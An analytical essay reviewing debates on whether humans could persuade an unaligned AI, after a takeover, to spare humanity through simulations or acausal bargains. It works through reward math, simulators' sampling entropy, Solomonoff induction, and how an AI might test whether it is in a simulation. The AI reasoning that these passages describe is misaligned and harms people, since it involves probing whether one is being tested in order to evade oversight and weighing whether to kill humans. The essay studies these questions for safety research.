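- If it hands power to an aligned successor that will protect it, they guarantee that it survives or finishes its task.
- If it only spares the humans, they toss a coin to decide whether it survives.
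- If it needlessly harms the humans, its chance of survival is at most 25 percent.

Matolcsi later agreed that asking for an aligned successor probably wouldn't work, because other civilizations could run simulations of the same AI and make their own demands.

Turchin defends the random draw by comparing it to trying to resurrect a particular person by filling a computer file with random quantum bits. You would have practically no chance of getting the right person. But if an enormous number of people in other branches were doing the same, one of them would produce the person you wanted, and you might produce someone that another of them wanted. Turchin concludes that the survivors needn't worry about modeling the wrong AI, because a wrong model of one AI is a correct model of another. The survivors would also waste far fewer attempts than the people attempting resurrection, because nearly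 all random files contain no person, whereas a realistic training run ends with an AI that humans could have built.

### Why the number of types cancels out

Suppose alignment succeeds in a share *h* of the worlds where humans build powerful AI, and an unaligned AI takes over in the rest. Each surviving civilization draws one unaligned AI and gives it a reward *R* if it spares its humans. A real AI gives up *c* by sparing its humans. Sort the unaligned AIs into types by their goals, and let *p*ᵢ be the share of type *i* among real unaligned AIs and *q*ᵢ its share among the AIs drawn.

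Now add up what happens across all the worlds if AIs of type *i* spare their humans. They control a share (1 − *h*)*p*ᵢ of the worlds and give up *c* in each, so they lose (1 − *h*)*p*ᵢ*c* in total. The survivors control a share *h* of the worlds, draw type *i* in a fraction *q*ᵢ of them, and pay *R* each time, so the AIs' goal gains *hq*ᵢ*R*. Sparing the humans is worthwhile for type *i* if

*hq*ᵢ*R* > (1 − *h*)*p*ᵢ*c*,

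which is the same as

*R*/*c* > ((1 − *h*)/*h*) × (*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ).

(This is the inequality for a single AI from the previous section, with a perfect judge and with *w* equal to *hq*ᵢ/((1 − *h*)*p*ᵢ).)

On the right-hand side, (1 − *h*)/*h* is the number of failed worlds for each successful one, and *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ is how common the type is divided by how often the survivors draw it. If the survivors sample accurately, *p*ᵢ equals *q*ᵢ for every type, so the reward only has to satisfy *R*/*c* > (1 − *h*)/*h*, however many types there are. With 2¹⁰⁰ equally common types, for example, *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are both 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and their ratio is still 1.

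Matolcsi makes this argument without algebra in a footnote. If the survivors can sample fairly accurately, every AI knows that its values are about as common among those humans devote resources to as among those of real unaligned AIs. He adds that he is a little worried he got it wrong, because acausal reasoning is hard. The algebra supports his argument, as long as AIs of the same type make the same choice and value resources in proportion to their amount.

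The sampling needn't be perfect either. Suppose alignment succeeds in one in five worlds, and the survivors offer ten times what an AI gives up by sparing its humans. Suppose also that there are three types of AI, and the survivors misjudge how common each one is.

| What the AI wants | Real share | Sampled share | *R*/*c* must exceed | Does it accept when *R*/*c* is 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 60% | 50% | 4 × 60/50 = 4.8 | Yes |
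| Gold obelisks | 30% | 10% | 4 × 30/10 = 12 | No |
| Corkscrews | 10% | 40% | 4 × 10/40 = 1 | Yes |

Only the obelisk builders refuse. The humans in the other 70 percent of failed worlds live, even though the survivors thought corkscrew makers were four times as common as they are. The survivors could win over the obelisk builders too by offering every AI a little more than twelve times the cost. If they found out how their sample was skewed, they could correct for it without spending more on average, by multiplying each reward by *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ. An obelisk builder would then get three times the standard reward and a corkscrew maker a quarter of it, and every type would accept if the standard reward were more than four times the cost.

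Sampling errors also can't make every type refuse, provided the survivors offer enough overall. Both sets of shares add up to 100 percent, so if the survivors draw one type too rarely, they draw another too often. For AIs that value resources in proportion to their amount and have a sensible decision theory, Greenblatt's condition for "enough" is that the resources that go toward rescuing civilizations, weighted by measure and added up over all worlds, must exceed the resources needed to keep those civilizations going. In the notation above, *hR* must be greater than (1 − *h*)*c*.

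An obelisk builder has a reason to refuse only if it realizes that the survivors draw its type too rarely. Matolcsi gives an example of two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. One is in the real world and the other is in a simulation run by aliens in another galaxy. Their worlds differ in many ways, but neither AI can work out which is real. God tells them that if the simulated AI gives up a planet, it will receive ten real ones, but if the real AI gives one up, it will get nothing in return. Each thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, so giving up a planet brings an even chance of gaining ten and an even chance of losing one. Matolcsi expects both to give up a planet, so the aliens can influence the real AI without copying it or even simulating an AI with the same goal. Soares doubted that real AIs would be so uncertain about which world was real,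 and the two then argued about how closely a sample could match reality.

### When there are too few survivors

Whether the bargain is worthwhile for an AI depends on the number of failed worlds for each successful one, not on the variety of possible AIs. Turchin guesses that alignment succeeds about 10 percent of the time, give or take a factor of ten, and suggests offering ten planets for each one that an AI leaves to humans. At exactly 10 percent, there are nine failed worlds for each successful one, so ten planets are barely enough. At 1 percent, there are 99, so the survivors would have to offer more than 99 planets.

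Soares considered a much worse case, in which only one civilization in a billion succeeds. Each survivor could toss 30 quantum coins to choose one of the billion civilizations that failed, then use a millionth of its universe to simulate that civilization or trade with the AI that destroyed it. Each failed world would get, on average, about one part in 10¹⁵ of a universe. (Soares put it at one in a quintillion, a thousand times less.) Soares estimates that a whole universe is worth about 2⁷⁵ stars, so the average share would still be around 40 million stars.

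An AI would leave a planet alone for that much, but it wouldn't delay its expansion by a year, because on Ord's figures it would lose about 200,000 times the reward. In the same discussion, Greenblatt acknowledged that if only about one branch in ten billion survived, this would be "rough from a trade perspective". The survivors would then struggle to compensate an AI for the delay, even if every AI wanted paperclips and the survivors knew it.

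Soares also asked why the survivors should deal with an AI at all. If they can draw a failed civilization at random, they could recreate its people and give them somewhere to live, without persuading an AI of anything. He wasn't convinced that this would be much harder than working out what to offer the AI that killed them. It could also take fewer planets per civilization saved. If four worlds fail for each one that succeeds, ten planets would save at most four Earths through the bargain, but could house the recreated populations of ten.

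But the people in the failed worlds would still die, and the survivors would have made new people like them. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the discussion, was unsure which of the two he would prefer. Matolcsi wants to stop AIs from killing people at all, and Greenblatt thinks this is also what matters under common-sense morality. Anyone who would be just as happy with the recreated people has little reason to bargain with AIs.

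### Bargaining with worlds that might not exist

The quantum wheel seems to require a multiverse in which many civilizations spin it. If there is only one world, and an AI has taken it over, no survivors exist anywhere to draw that AI or any other. Matolcsi initially thought that people who reject the multiverse shouldn't think in terms of acausal trade at all. He advised them to go back to his simulations, where the variety of goals doesn't matter as long as each AI thinks it is probably in a simulation run by humans.

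Greenblatt replied that the argument should work without simulations or a multiverse, so long as the AI is "UDT-ish" and has a reasonable prior. A prior is the probabilities an agent starts with before it sees any evidence. The same inequality follows from the prior if *h* is the probability that humans will succeed at alignment, instead of the share of worlds where they do. Suppose *h* is 0.2 and the reward is ten planets for one. Under the prior, an AI policy of sparing humans has an 80 percent chance of giving up a planet and a 20 percent chance of leading to a world where survivors draw an AI at random and give it ten. If the sampling is accurate, both probabilities shrink by the same factor for any particular type of AI, so the policy gains two planets for every 0.8 it loses.

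An AI that follows UDT will stick to this policy even if it later learns that humans failed and that nobody will ever compensate it. Matolcsi deferred to Greenblatt about this, and asked only whether one civilization could still choose a single AI at random and deal with it, without simulating them all. Greenblatt thought it could. Another participant suggested that the civilization might instead compute an average over the possible AIs and divide the resources it offers among their goals, much like the mixture that Soares considered. To an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, a guaranteed millionth of a galaxy is worth as much as a one-in-a-million chance of the whole galaxy. The divided offer looked worthless in the 2¹⁰⁰ calculation only because that calculation did not multiply what the AI would give up by the equally tiny chance that this particular AI would take over.

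Without a multiverse, the bargain is much harder for both sides to accept. The AI gives up a planet for a reward that exists only in a world that never existed. If humans succeed instead, they give up ten planets for the sake of people who never needed saving. Anthony DiGiovanni, who took part in the same discussion, says he cares only about the real world and sees no good reason to act as though he cared about nonexistent ones. An AI that agreed with him would keep its planet unless it thought the survivors were real or that it might be in one of their simulations.

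James Faville argued that an agent might deal with partners who turn out not to exist if it values extra resources highly enough, because it could then choose from a wider range of offers. People who want insurance have less reason to do so, because they want to be sure help will arrive. The people who would make this bargain mostly think of it as insurance, so they may be harder to persuade than a paperclip maximizer.

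### Goals that the survivors would refuse to serve

Paperclips, obelisks and corkscrews are pointless but harmless. Matolcsi would even tolerate an AI that wanted to fill its planets with rats on heroin. But an AI trained on human data might well have strong preferences about people or other sentient beings, and it might be monstrous to give such an AI ten planets. He thinks this problem is more likely to cause trouble than most of the other obstacles he lists, such as the difficulty of building convincing simulations.

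If the survivors refuse to serve an AI's goal, they can't make up for it by offering a larger reward. However often they draw that AI, they never reward it, so its effective *q*ᵢ is zero and no value of *R* satisfies the inequality. An AI that wanted something humans would obviously find abhorrent could probably foresee this, so it would have no reason to spare them in the hope of a reward.

Matolcsi proposes that the survivors negotiate. They would promise that if the AI commits to leaving its humans alone, they will look for something that they can accept and that it values as much as ten planets of what it really wants. He gives the example of an AI that loves fox-hunting. The survivors might give it 30 planets instead of ten, on condition that it hunts only robot foxes that can't feel anything. The AI finds robot foxes less authentic but still enjoys hunting them. If it values a planet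 of robot foxes a third as much as a planet of real ones, the 30 planets are worth as much to it as the original ten, and the survivors give up three times as many planets for each AI of this kind that they draw.

If an AI is going to fill a whole universe with something terrible, the survivors might want to ask it for more than the safety of the Earth. Even a total utilitarian, who would reject the original bargain, might trade with it to prevent this. Matolcsi suggests the survivors could give it a great deal if it committed never to do the things they found most objectionable.

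Humans will have nothing to offer some AIs. An AI might care only about the particular humans in its own world and want to take away their freedom. The survivors couldn't let it do that to conscious simulated people. If the simulated people were actors or mindless imitations, the AI might lose interest once it found out. Matolcsi accepts that if no compromise is possible, an AI might conclude that it has nothing to gain and destroy the Earth.

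He also describes a type of AI that the survivors would never simulate, because he insists that they must never create anyone who won't end up glad to have existed. This AI is miserable from the moment it exists, in proportion to how much of the universe isn't made of paperclips, but it doesn't want to be shut down because it still wants to fill the universe with them. If one appeared in the real world, it could infer that it wasn't in a simulation and was free to kill everyone. Matolcsi considers such an AI unlikely, and would rather accept the risk than break the rule.

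So the bargain protects people only in worlds where the AI wants something the survivors are willing to provide. In the example with three types of AI, if the 60 percent that want paperclips instead wanted something too terrible for the survivors to provide, only the corkscrew makers would accept an offer of ten times what they would give up by sparing humans. The humans in 90 percent of failed worlds would then die.

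### How varied the goals might be

The number of types of AI cancels out, but the survivors would find it easier to sample accurately if AIs tended to end up with similar goals. Some evidence exists on how similar language models' values are, but none of it comes from AIs capable of taking over a world.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how strongly various models preferred one outcome to another, and compared the results for every pair of models. Larger models had more similar preferences, even across model families. The paper suggests this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If the trend continued up to AIs that could take over, their goals would vary far less than the list of paperclips and obelisks suggests, and would be more likely to concern people.

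*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preferences between countries changed with the context in which people used it, and questioned whether models have stable values of their own. Two models that look alike in one setting might therefore differ in another, and either might behave differently after taking over a world.

Training might also push AIs toward the same goal, whatever their makers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) hypothesizes that when developers train a model by rewarding good results, it tends to start seeking the reward itself. Paying attention to what the grader rewards reliably scores well under almost any system of rewards, so models trained for very different tasks could end up with much the same aim. This would help the survivors, because Matolcsi expects that an AI whose only goal is to protect its reward could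 be satisfied with few resources. But the hypothesis concerns the main cause of reward-seeking, and doesn't show that an AI would still have no other goal after taking over.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about repeated training runs. The study put each of three language models through five kinds of further training, with different mixtures of political examples. It repeated the training with three random seeds, which changed the order of the examples and some of the starting values, and then measured how far each model agreed with Democratic positions. The typical spread between seeds was small, from 0.012 to 0.076 on the study's agreement score, depending on the model and the kind of training.

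These runs all started from the same three models, and the training examples for each mixture stayed the same. They measure how chance affects the last stage of training. They don't show how the AI would differ if another company had built it, or had built it ten years later from different data. Survivors who varied only the random seed would probably generate nearly the same AI every time. They would miss the AIs that other companies and other histories could have produced, so those AIs would have no reason to spare anyone.

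## Whether the simulated AIs would resemble the real one

Survivors could do much better than varying the random seed by rerunning history with different companies, data and decades. But Soares argued, in the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, that even a very careful sample would consist of AIs that seem plausible to the survivors, not the AIs that physics actually produces. He and Matolcsi eventually agreed to bet on this, and Soares conceded most of the point while they were working out the terms.

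### Gas in a box

Soares compares the branches of the quantum multiverse to thin, wiggly curves etched all over a disk. The curves are the histories that have appreciable measure under physics, and the rest of the disk is histories that look just as reasonable but hardly ever happen. Someone can easily pick a random point on the disk and draw a believable curve through it, but picking only points that lie on the real curves is much harder.

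He explains the difficulty with an analogy. Suppose someone squeezed a mole of gas (about 6 × 10²³ molecules) into one corner of a box, then released it and left it for 13 billion years. You know the size of the box and can measure the pressure and temperature. You also have a lot of computing power, but far too little to follow every molecule from the start. You could easily describe an arrangement of molecules that looked right. But if you ran the laws of physics backward from any arrangement the gas could really be in, every molecule would return to the corner. Almost none of the arrangements that look right would do this.

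Entropy is uncertainty measured in bits. Suppose the corner was an eighth of the box. Someone who knew this and could follow every molecule would be no more uncertain about the gas now than at the start. You know only that each molecule is somewhere in the box, so you have three more bits of uncertainty per molecule. Your distribution therefore has about 1.8 × 10²⁴ bits more entropy than theirs.

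Soares's guesses about the survivors are far lower than this. He thought that if they devoted whole stars to the problem, they would probably still have at least 50 bits of excess entropy, and could easily have 1,000. Starting the simulation a little earlier wouldn't help much. If you guess where the molecules were ten minutes ago, when the gas was slightly more compressed, and simulate forward from there, you end up almost as uncertain as before. By analogy, survivors who start with a society on the verge of building AI have already guessed at nearly everything that matters. Soares thought they would have to start close to the big bang.

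People in branches that split from ours very late might already have the right AI's code. But Soares expects nearly all of them to be dead too, because by then it would have been too late to save them. In his view, then, almost none of the survivors who could offer the AI something would know which AI to run. How few branches might survive is a separate dispute, about how much humans could offer.

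### What the excess would cost

Let *N* be the excess entropy, in bits, of the survivors' distribution. The survivors spread their draws over 2ᴺ times as many AIs as physics produces, so they draw each real type 1/2ᴺ as often as it occurs. In the notation of the previous section, *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ is 2ᴺ for every AI that actually takes over a world.

That section showed that sampling errors can't make every type refuse. This doesn't answer Soares's objection, because the types that the survivors draw too often are AIs that never arise in the real world. Those AIs would accept the offer, but they have no real humans to spare.

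Suppose that alignment succeeds half the time and that sparing the humans costs an AI one star. The reachable universe contains about 2⁷⁵ stars, by Soares's estimate. If AIs knew how badly the survivors sampled, the survivors would have to offer the following:

| Excess entropy | Stars the reward must exceed | Share of the survivors' universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 part in 4 × 10²² |
| 10 bits | About 1,000 | 1 part in 4 × 10¹⁹ |
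| 50 bits | About 10¹⁵ | 1 part in 34 million |
| 75 bits | About 4 × 10²² | All of it |
| 1,000 bits | About 10³⁰¹ | More than exists |

So 50 bits would be a large but manageable number if success were common. If only one civilization in a billion succeeded, that would add 30 bits, for a total of 80. That would be too many, and Soares concluded that survivors in this position could not trade for even one star. An AI would see them "frantically offering all sorts of junk", almost none of which it wanted.

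### The two maximizers

Matolcsi couldn't see how this objection applied to his original proposal. When survivors run simulations, he said, it only matters that the AI can't tell a simulation from reality. In his example from the previous section, the paperclip maximizer and the corkscrew maximizer would each give up a planet because neither knew which of them was real. God had also told them that they were the only AIs in the universe, so each thought it had an even chance of being real and expected to gain 4.5 planets.

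Soares answered that the misleading part was what God said. By telling the AIs that there are only two of them, God implies that the two have about the same measure. (Another participant added that an AI would hardly believe the message unless it came from something very powerful, whose presence would itself suggest a simulation.) A real AI gets no such assurance and has to look at its world to judge whether it is real or simulated. If the probability that it is real is *p*, Soares put the probability that it is in a simulation at about *p* × 2⁻ᴺ, because the simulators could have run 2ᴺ different simulations and only one of those would have been this one.

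If *N* is 10, the AI is about a thousand times as likely to be real as simulated. If it then accepted an offer of ten planets for one, it would expect to gain about a hundredth of a planet and lose almost a whole one. An excess of 3.4 bits would be enough to make it refuse that offer. The simulators could restore the balance only by running 2ᴺ times as many simulations and rewarding every AI in them, and Soares pointed out that nobody has the resources for that.

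### Why the AI pays the penalty twice

Matolcsi replied that Soares had applied the penalty to only one of the two hypotheses. Like the simulators, the AI can't tell which histories physics favors. The history it sees is one of a vast number that seem equally plausible, so it has to count seeing that one as a coincidence of *N* bits whether its world is real or simulated. The probability that the world is real is then also *p* × 2⁻ᴺ, and the two penalties cancel.

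He illustrated this by supposing that civilizations align AI in half of all branches, and that each one that succeeds runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. A young AI that has just taken over a world knows only these figures and that it comes from a civilization confined to one planet. For every two branches, there is one real AI in its position and two simulated ones, so it should put the probability that it is in a simulation at 2/3.

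The AI now observes that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, that the species that built it has two eyes, and that its creator is called Sam Altman. Some of these facts might be very rare in real worlds, but the AI doesn't know which. Suppose that, as far as it can tell, a history like this one had a one in 1,000 chance of arising in any given real world, and it has no reason to think the chance was different in a simulation. The odds that it is in a simulation were two to one before it looked. They are now 2/1,000 to 1/1,000, which is still two to one. On Soares's account, ten bits of detail would have cut the probability of being in a simulation from 67 percent to about 0.2 percent.

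Both calculations are correct, but for AIs that know different things. Suppose 100 plausible histories end with an AI taking over, each AI with its own goal, and physics always produces the same history. The survivors can't work out which one, so they choose histories to simulate at random. Out of 200 civilizations, 100 fail and 100 succeed, and those that succeed run two simulations each. There are then 100 real AIs, all with the same history, and 200 simulated ones, about two for each history. As before, a real AI loses one planet if it spares its humans, and a simulated one gains ten.

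| What the AI knows | Real AIs it could be | Simulated AIs it could be | Chance that it is in a simulation | Planets they gain and lose by sparing humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it is a young AI that has taken over | 100 | 200 | 2/3 | 2,000 and 100 |
| Its own history, but not which history physics produces | 1 on average | 2 | 2/3 | 20 and 1 |
| Its own history, and that physics produces it | 100 | 2 | 2% | 20 and 100 |

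The average of one in the second row comes from a 1 percent chance of 100 real AIs with this history and a 99 percent chance of none. The second and third rows differ by Soares's factor of 2ᴺ. When the AI learns that physics produces its history, its odds of being in a simulation fall by a factor of 100, or about 6.6 bits, which equals the survivors' excess entropy in this example.

The bargain can still work despite the survivors' ignorance, as long as the AI shares it. The real AIs still lose from the deal, since their goal ends up with 20 planets after they give up 100. But an AI in the second row can't know that it is one of the losers, and accepting is a good bet given what it knows. The bargain fails only if the AI can move from the second row to the third before it commits. Matolcsi saw no reason why a young AI would know more about which worlds are real than a civilization with an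 entire universe's resources and superintelligent help.

Soares's premise seems to support him here. If even a mature superintelligence would be 1,000 bits short of knowing what physics produces, an AI that has just taken over one planet should be at least as far from knowing that its own history is among the real ones. You could check a single arrangement of gas by running it backward to see whether it returned to the corner, but only if you knew the position and velocity of every molecule. To check its past this way, an AI would need similarly complete knowledge of its surroundings, including light that left the Earth long ago.

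### From a probability to a decision

The figure of 2/3 is less radical than it may seem. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) gives a new argument that we ourselves are much more likely to be in a computer simulation than at the ground level of reality. He also considers how far this argument depends on an internalist conception of evidence, which says roughly that your evidence depends only on what goes on in your own mind. Matolcsi's calculation raises the same issue, because it assumes that a real AI and a simulated one have the same evidence when everything looks the same to them. If a real AI's evidence included the fact that it was looking at a real planet, the simulated AI would lack that evidence, though neither could tell from the inside which of them had it.

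Bostrom worried that an ambitious AI would act as though its world were real, even if it thought it might be in a simulation. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), Matolcsi says he thinks he is probably in a simulation, yet bets as if he were in the real world. Money would be worth much more to him if he could use it to affect a whole universe than if someone were about to switch the simulation off. He concludes that agents should weight each possibility by both its probability and how much their choice would matter in it.

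The survivors' offer is designed to pass this test, because the reward is planets in the real universe. An AI with a 2/3 chance of being in a simulation expects to gain about 6.7 planets and lose a third of one if it spares its humans. The survivors hand over 20 planets for each real AI that gives one up. An AI that maximizes expected value would accept just as readily if they ran a single simulation and handed over all 20 planets there.

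### What Soares conceded

Matolcsi eventually proposed that they each stake $100 and let one or three judges decide who was right, and Soares agreed to three. They never needed the judges, because after the two had tried to draft the terms in private, Soares posted a correction saying that Matolcsi had convinced him of two things.

The first was that the simulators' distribution need not have more entropy than physics "in any relevant sense". The simulators may be very uncertain about which AIs are real, but their simulations are themselves physical events, and they take place in branches with a high measure. In the extreme case, the simulators could avoid guessing by watching for life that had evolved in their own part of the universe, waiting until it was about to launch an unaligned AI, and using that AI as their sample, so that the sample would come from physics itself. Soares noted that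 there may be no such aliens nearby, and that the simulators might not be able to hide from them without using a lot of resources, but he thought that imagining a world without these obstacles was enough to support the argument.

The second point covers survivors who have to guess. Soares accepted that even if the survivors' distribution has high entropy, unaligned AIs should take the deal, as long as the simulations are compelling and there is "no predictable-to-them difference" between the values of AIs that come from physics and those of AIs that come from the simulations. If there is no such difference, unaligned AIs as a whole end up controlling more of the multiverse by accepting. Each AI can then expect to control more too, assuming it can't tell which kind it is.

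He called his claim that simulators must concentrate on real AIs "straightforwardly incorrect", but he still thought the proposal amounted to a sale to local aliens and that hiding from the AI served no purpose. A civilization could introduce itself, buy the makers from the AI for one star and give them another, instead of secretly testing the AI and rewarding it with two stars for giving one to its makers. The result would be the same, as long as AIs could predict that someone might make such an offer and so kept copies of their makers.

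Matolcsi replied that humans should both run simulations and buy freedom for doomed aliens. An AI might eventually notice that there were no friendly aliens within reach, but it would still have a reason to spare its humans if it knew that civilizations also ran simulations.

### Which AIs have to match

Under Soares's condition, the survivors need the real AIs and the simulated ones to form a single group whose members can't tell whether they are real or simulated. The match has to hold only for the group as a whole, so the survivors don't need to simulate the AI that killed their counterparts, or even one with the same goal.

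As with the obelisk builders, a difference between real and simulated AIs is harmless unless an AI can predict it. If most real AIs want paperclips and most simulated ones want corkscrews, a paperclip maximizer that works this out will conclude that it is probably real and may keep its planet. The corkscrew maximizers will still cooperate, but few of them have real humans in their power.

Some differences would be easy for an AI to predict because they would follow from the survivors' own principles. The previous section described AIs that the survivors would refuse to reward, or would never create because the AIs would be miserable. Matolcsi raises the more general possibility that survivors might decide it was wrong to create any sentient AI in a simulation. A sentient AI in the real world would then know that it wasn't in a simulation, which "defeats the whole purpose of the proposal".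 He therefore accepts that the survivors will have to create AIs that may be sentient, and that they will owe a decent life even to those that fail the test.

An AI that was unsure whether it was sentient couldn't use this clue. One commenter, discussing whether people can know that they are conscious, imagined a program trying to find out the color of the server rack it runs on. Its only way to check is to call a function that always returns "blue". If programs on red racks also get "blue", the program can't tell which color its own rack is. Similarly, the real and simulated AIs can't tell which they are if every check they can make gives both of them the same result.

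### The argument from Solomonoff induction

A commenter, dxu, thought Soares had conceded too much. Before the bet, dxu had defended him with an argument from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The method uses every computer program that would output the observations so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so short programs count most.

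An AI that reasons this way would weigh different programs that reproduce its observations. Some model the quantum multiverse, pick out a branch, and read off what an AI there would see. Others also model the multiverse, but they pick out a branch that contains a spacefaring civilization, find one particular simulation in it, and read off what an AI in that simulation would see. The extra step makes these programs longer. If it takes 40 bits, a program that includes it gets about a trillionth of the weight of one that doesn't.

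There may be many more programs of the second kind, but Dxu didn't expect their number to make up for their length. Spacefaring civilizations arise much later, when the multiverse has split into exponentially more branches, so picking out the right branch takes more bits. Many of those branches contain no such civilization, or none that simulates its ancestors, or none that is running this particular simulation.

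Matolcsi thought the descriptions of the real and simulated AIs would be about equally long. A program that finds the real AI has to specify a branch, the planet Earth, and a time and place on it, while one that finds the simulated AI has to specify a branch, the planet where the server stands, and a time and place on the simulated Earth. Even if the server made a difference, survivors could instead let life evolve on a distant physical planet, and Solomonoff induction doesn't favor Earth over another planet. Soares replied that this would be right if the simulators could run only one simulation, but they have 2ᴺ to choose from, so it takes *N* more bits to specify which one they chose.

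Other work on Solomonoff induction suggests that the extra step doesn't always make a program longer overall. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu points out that a different universe might be simpler than ours, so the shortest way to reproduce someone's observations might be to run that universe and find the person in a simulation there. Matolcsi notes that even a single simulation could outweigh reality if its location were very easy to describe. He finds this way of weighting observers "very wacky", and mentions a friend's example that humanity, by creating the hottest object in the known universe, made everyone near it easier to locate and so gave them more weight.

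Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) points out that Solomonoff induction doesn't predict that it is running on a computer, even though anything that makes predictions about our universe must be part of it. Wyeth thinks this mistake gives some support to the idea that simulators could influence its predictions, but still has many reservations. An actual AI would know that it was a program running on a computer, so it would have more reason than Solomonoff induction to consider who might be running it.

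After the concession, dxu restated the argument in a form that doesn't depend on counting bits. If the simulators are so uncertain, nearly all the histories they might simulate never occur in any real branch. An ideal reasoner should therefore expect that, if it is in a simulation, its world will probably differ noticeably from a real one. When it finds itself in a world that physics does produce, it has ruled out almost all the simulations it might have been in. In the most extreme case, its exact surroundings occur in one real branch and no simulator has run them, so it could immediately and correctly conclude that it was not in a simulation.

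This reasoner is in the third row of the table above. It knows which histories physics produces because it can run every program, including the one that computes the whole multiverse, and no real machine can do that. Dxu acknowledged that the argument relied on telling a very good simulation from a perfect one, which a limited reasoner can't do, and that it wasn't clear how the argument would apply to such a reasoner. So dxu's argument is a good reason to think an ideal predictor would refuse the bargain, but it doesn't show that a young AI would.

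Soares had tried to close this gap before he conceded. He argued that any AI has to assume it has an orderly past stretching back to the big bang, even though it can't run the calculation to check. The alternative, that it is a chance arrangement of matter with false memories, would take enormously longer to describe. AIs that made this assumption wrongly would be a problem for the method, but Soares pointed out that they don't exist. He admitted that this felt like a "too-clever-by-half inelegant hack", and that nobody yet has a proper theory of how minds much smaller than the universe should reason. The assumption doesn't settle the dispute, because by his own account it leaves an AI convinced that it is either real or in a simulation that someone has tried hard to make look real.

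### Whether the AI could find out

Soares replied to dxu that he still thought even another superintelligence would find it "pretty hard to fool a superintelligence" about whether it was in a simulation. If he is right, simulators can get much less from bargaining than Matolcsi hopes, except where they use real aliens as their sample.

An AI might detect a simulation without computing what physics produces, by noticing a mistake such as a fossil record that didn't fit the geology. Finding one mistake can be much easier than avoiding them all. Checking for mistakes would also help an AI in the real world, because every check that found nothing would make it more confident that its world was real. Suppose it starts with odds of two to one that it is in a simulation and runs checks that would expose 99 percent of simulations. If it finds nothing, the odds fall to one to 50, and ten planets are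 no longer enough.

The survivors could allow for this. Soares assumed that they would discard any AI that could tell it was in a simulation. They would then have to either run more simulations, so that enough passed every check the AI could make, or offer a larger reward in the ones that passed. In the example, running a hundred times as many simulations would bring the odds back to two to one. But running more wouldn't help if no simulation could pass.

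Matolcsi considers it very unlikely that the survivors would fail at this. They control the simulated AI's sensors and could even interfere with its thinking. The AI can't be sure what kinds of computer exist outside its world, or whether the same laws of physics apply there, so it can't know what would take too much computing power to simulate. He also suggests that the survivors could tamper with a simulated AI's estimate of how likely humans were to succeed at alignment, to make it very low. A real AI that arrived at a low estimate would then have to wonder whether someone had tampered with it. He isn't sure this would be ethical.

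Soares worried instead that simulators who intercepted a great many of an AI's internal checks would strain the trade and come close to making a threat, which a sensible AI would ignore. If the survivors alter how a simulated AI thinks, its choice is also weaker evidence of what an unaltered AI would do in the real world.

The AI's most powerful tests would be to build much smarter successors, to spread through space so that the simulators had to model far more of the universe, or to run computations too large for them to handle. Matolcsi doubts that it could do anything very resource-intensive without leaving its planet. Under his timing rule, the AI would also lose something by testing. Testing may be risky for humans too. Physicists have proposed a test of whether our own universe is a simulation, and the philosopher Preston Greene examines the danger that such experiments would prompt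 the simulators to shut the simulation down.

The timing rule means the survivors have to keep an AI uncertain only until it has rewritten its own code, so they never have to deceive a mature superintelligence.

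## What the AI must know about the humans

The timing rule makes the AI decide early, when it may know very little about the survivors it is bargaining with. The bargain needs prediction in both directions, so the AI also has to judge whether they would reward it for sparing its humans. In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt questioned whether it could do this in time.

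### The timing problem

An AI gives up the most by sparing humans during its takeover and just afterwards. Killing people may help it take over, and working around them slows it down until it has begun to spread through space. Habryka pointed out that during a year's delay, someone could also build a rival AI or an asteroid could strike. By Ord's and Soares's figures, the AI would lose about 8 trillion stars from a year's delay alone. Once it has spread to other stars, it gives up little more than the use of one star by leaving the humans alone.

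Greenblatt worries that an AI won't necessarily be very good at prediction when it has to make most of this sacrifice. The survivors might then know that the AI's early choices don't depend on what they would do. The AI would know this too, and there would be no trade, even if the survivors could predict the AI perfectly.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested that the AI could keep the humans alive until it could run powerful simulations, then kill them if the trade turned out not to be worthwhile. Greenblatt replied that most of the expected loss from keeping humans alive comes before the AI is that smart. Shlegeris agreed, and noted that people are often thinking of the sunlight that humans would use, which the AI doesn't have to give up until late. On the figures above, an AI that waited a year and then killed everyone would save one star after losing 8 trillion.

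The AI would use far fewer resources if it killed everyone at once, kept scans of their brains, and decided later whether to revive them. Greenblatt observed that people obviously don't want this. Matolcsi would give two planets for it instead of ten, provided his superintelligent advisers assured him that the copies had experiences like the originals'.

Habryka didn't see why the AI would have to know anything in advance, because superintelligences in ordinary acausal trade can negotiate with one another for as long as they like. That works when they are trading distant galaxies, but here the humans could be dead before the negotiations began.

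### Why the AI can't just guess

An AI that couldn't predict the survivors might still spare its humans because it guessed that the survivors would probably reward it. But if it would make the same guess whatever the survivors were going to do, they have no reason to reward it.

Suppose there is one surviving civilization for each failed one. The survivors value saving an Earth as much as 100 planets, and are considering giving ten planets to any AI that spares its humans. If AIs spare their humans 60 percent of the time whether or not they expect anything in return, the survivors would give up six planets on average and save nobody, so they do better to keep the planets. An AI that works this out will expect nothing from them and will kill its humans. This is the same problem as with the rock, with the AI in the rock's place.

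Let *s* be the probability that an AI spares its humans if the survivors would pay, and *g* the probability if they wouldn't. If the survivors value an Earth at *V* and pay *R* for it, paying is worthwhile for them only if

*V*(*s* − *g*) > *sR*.

The AI's decision doesn't have to depend very much on whether the survivors would pay to meet this condition. In the example, an AI that spares its humans 60 percent of the time when the survivors would pay meets it by sparing them less than 54 percent of the time when the survivors wouldn't.

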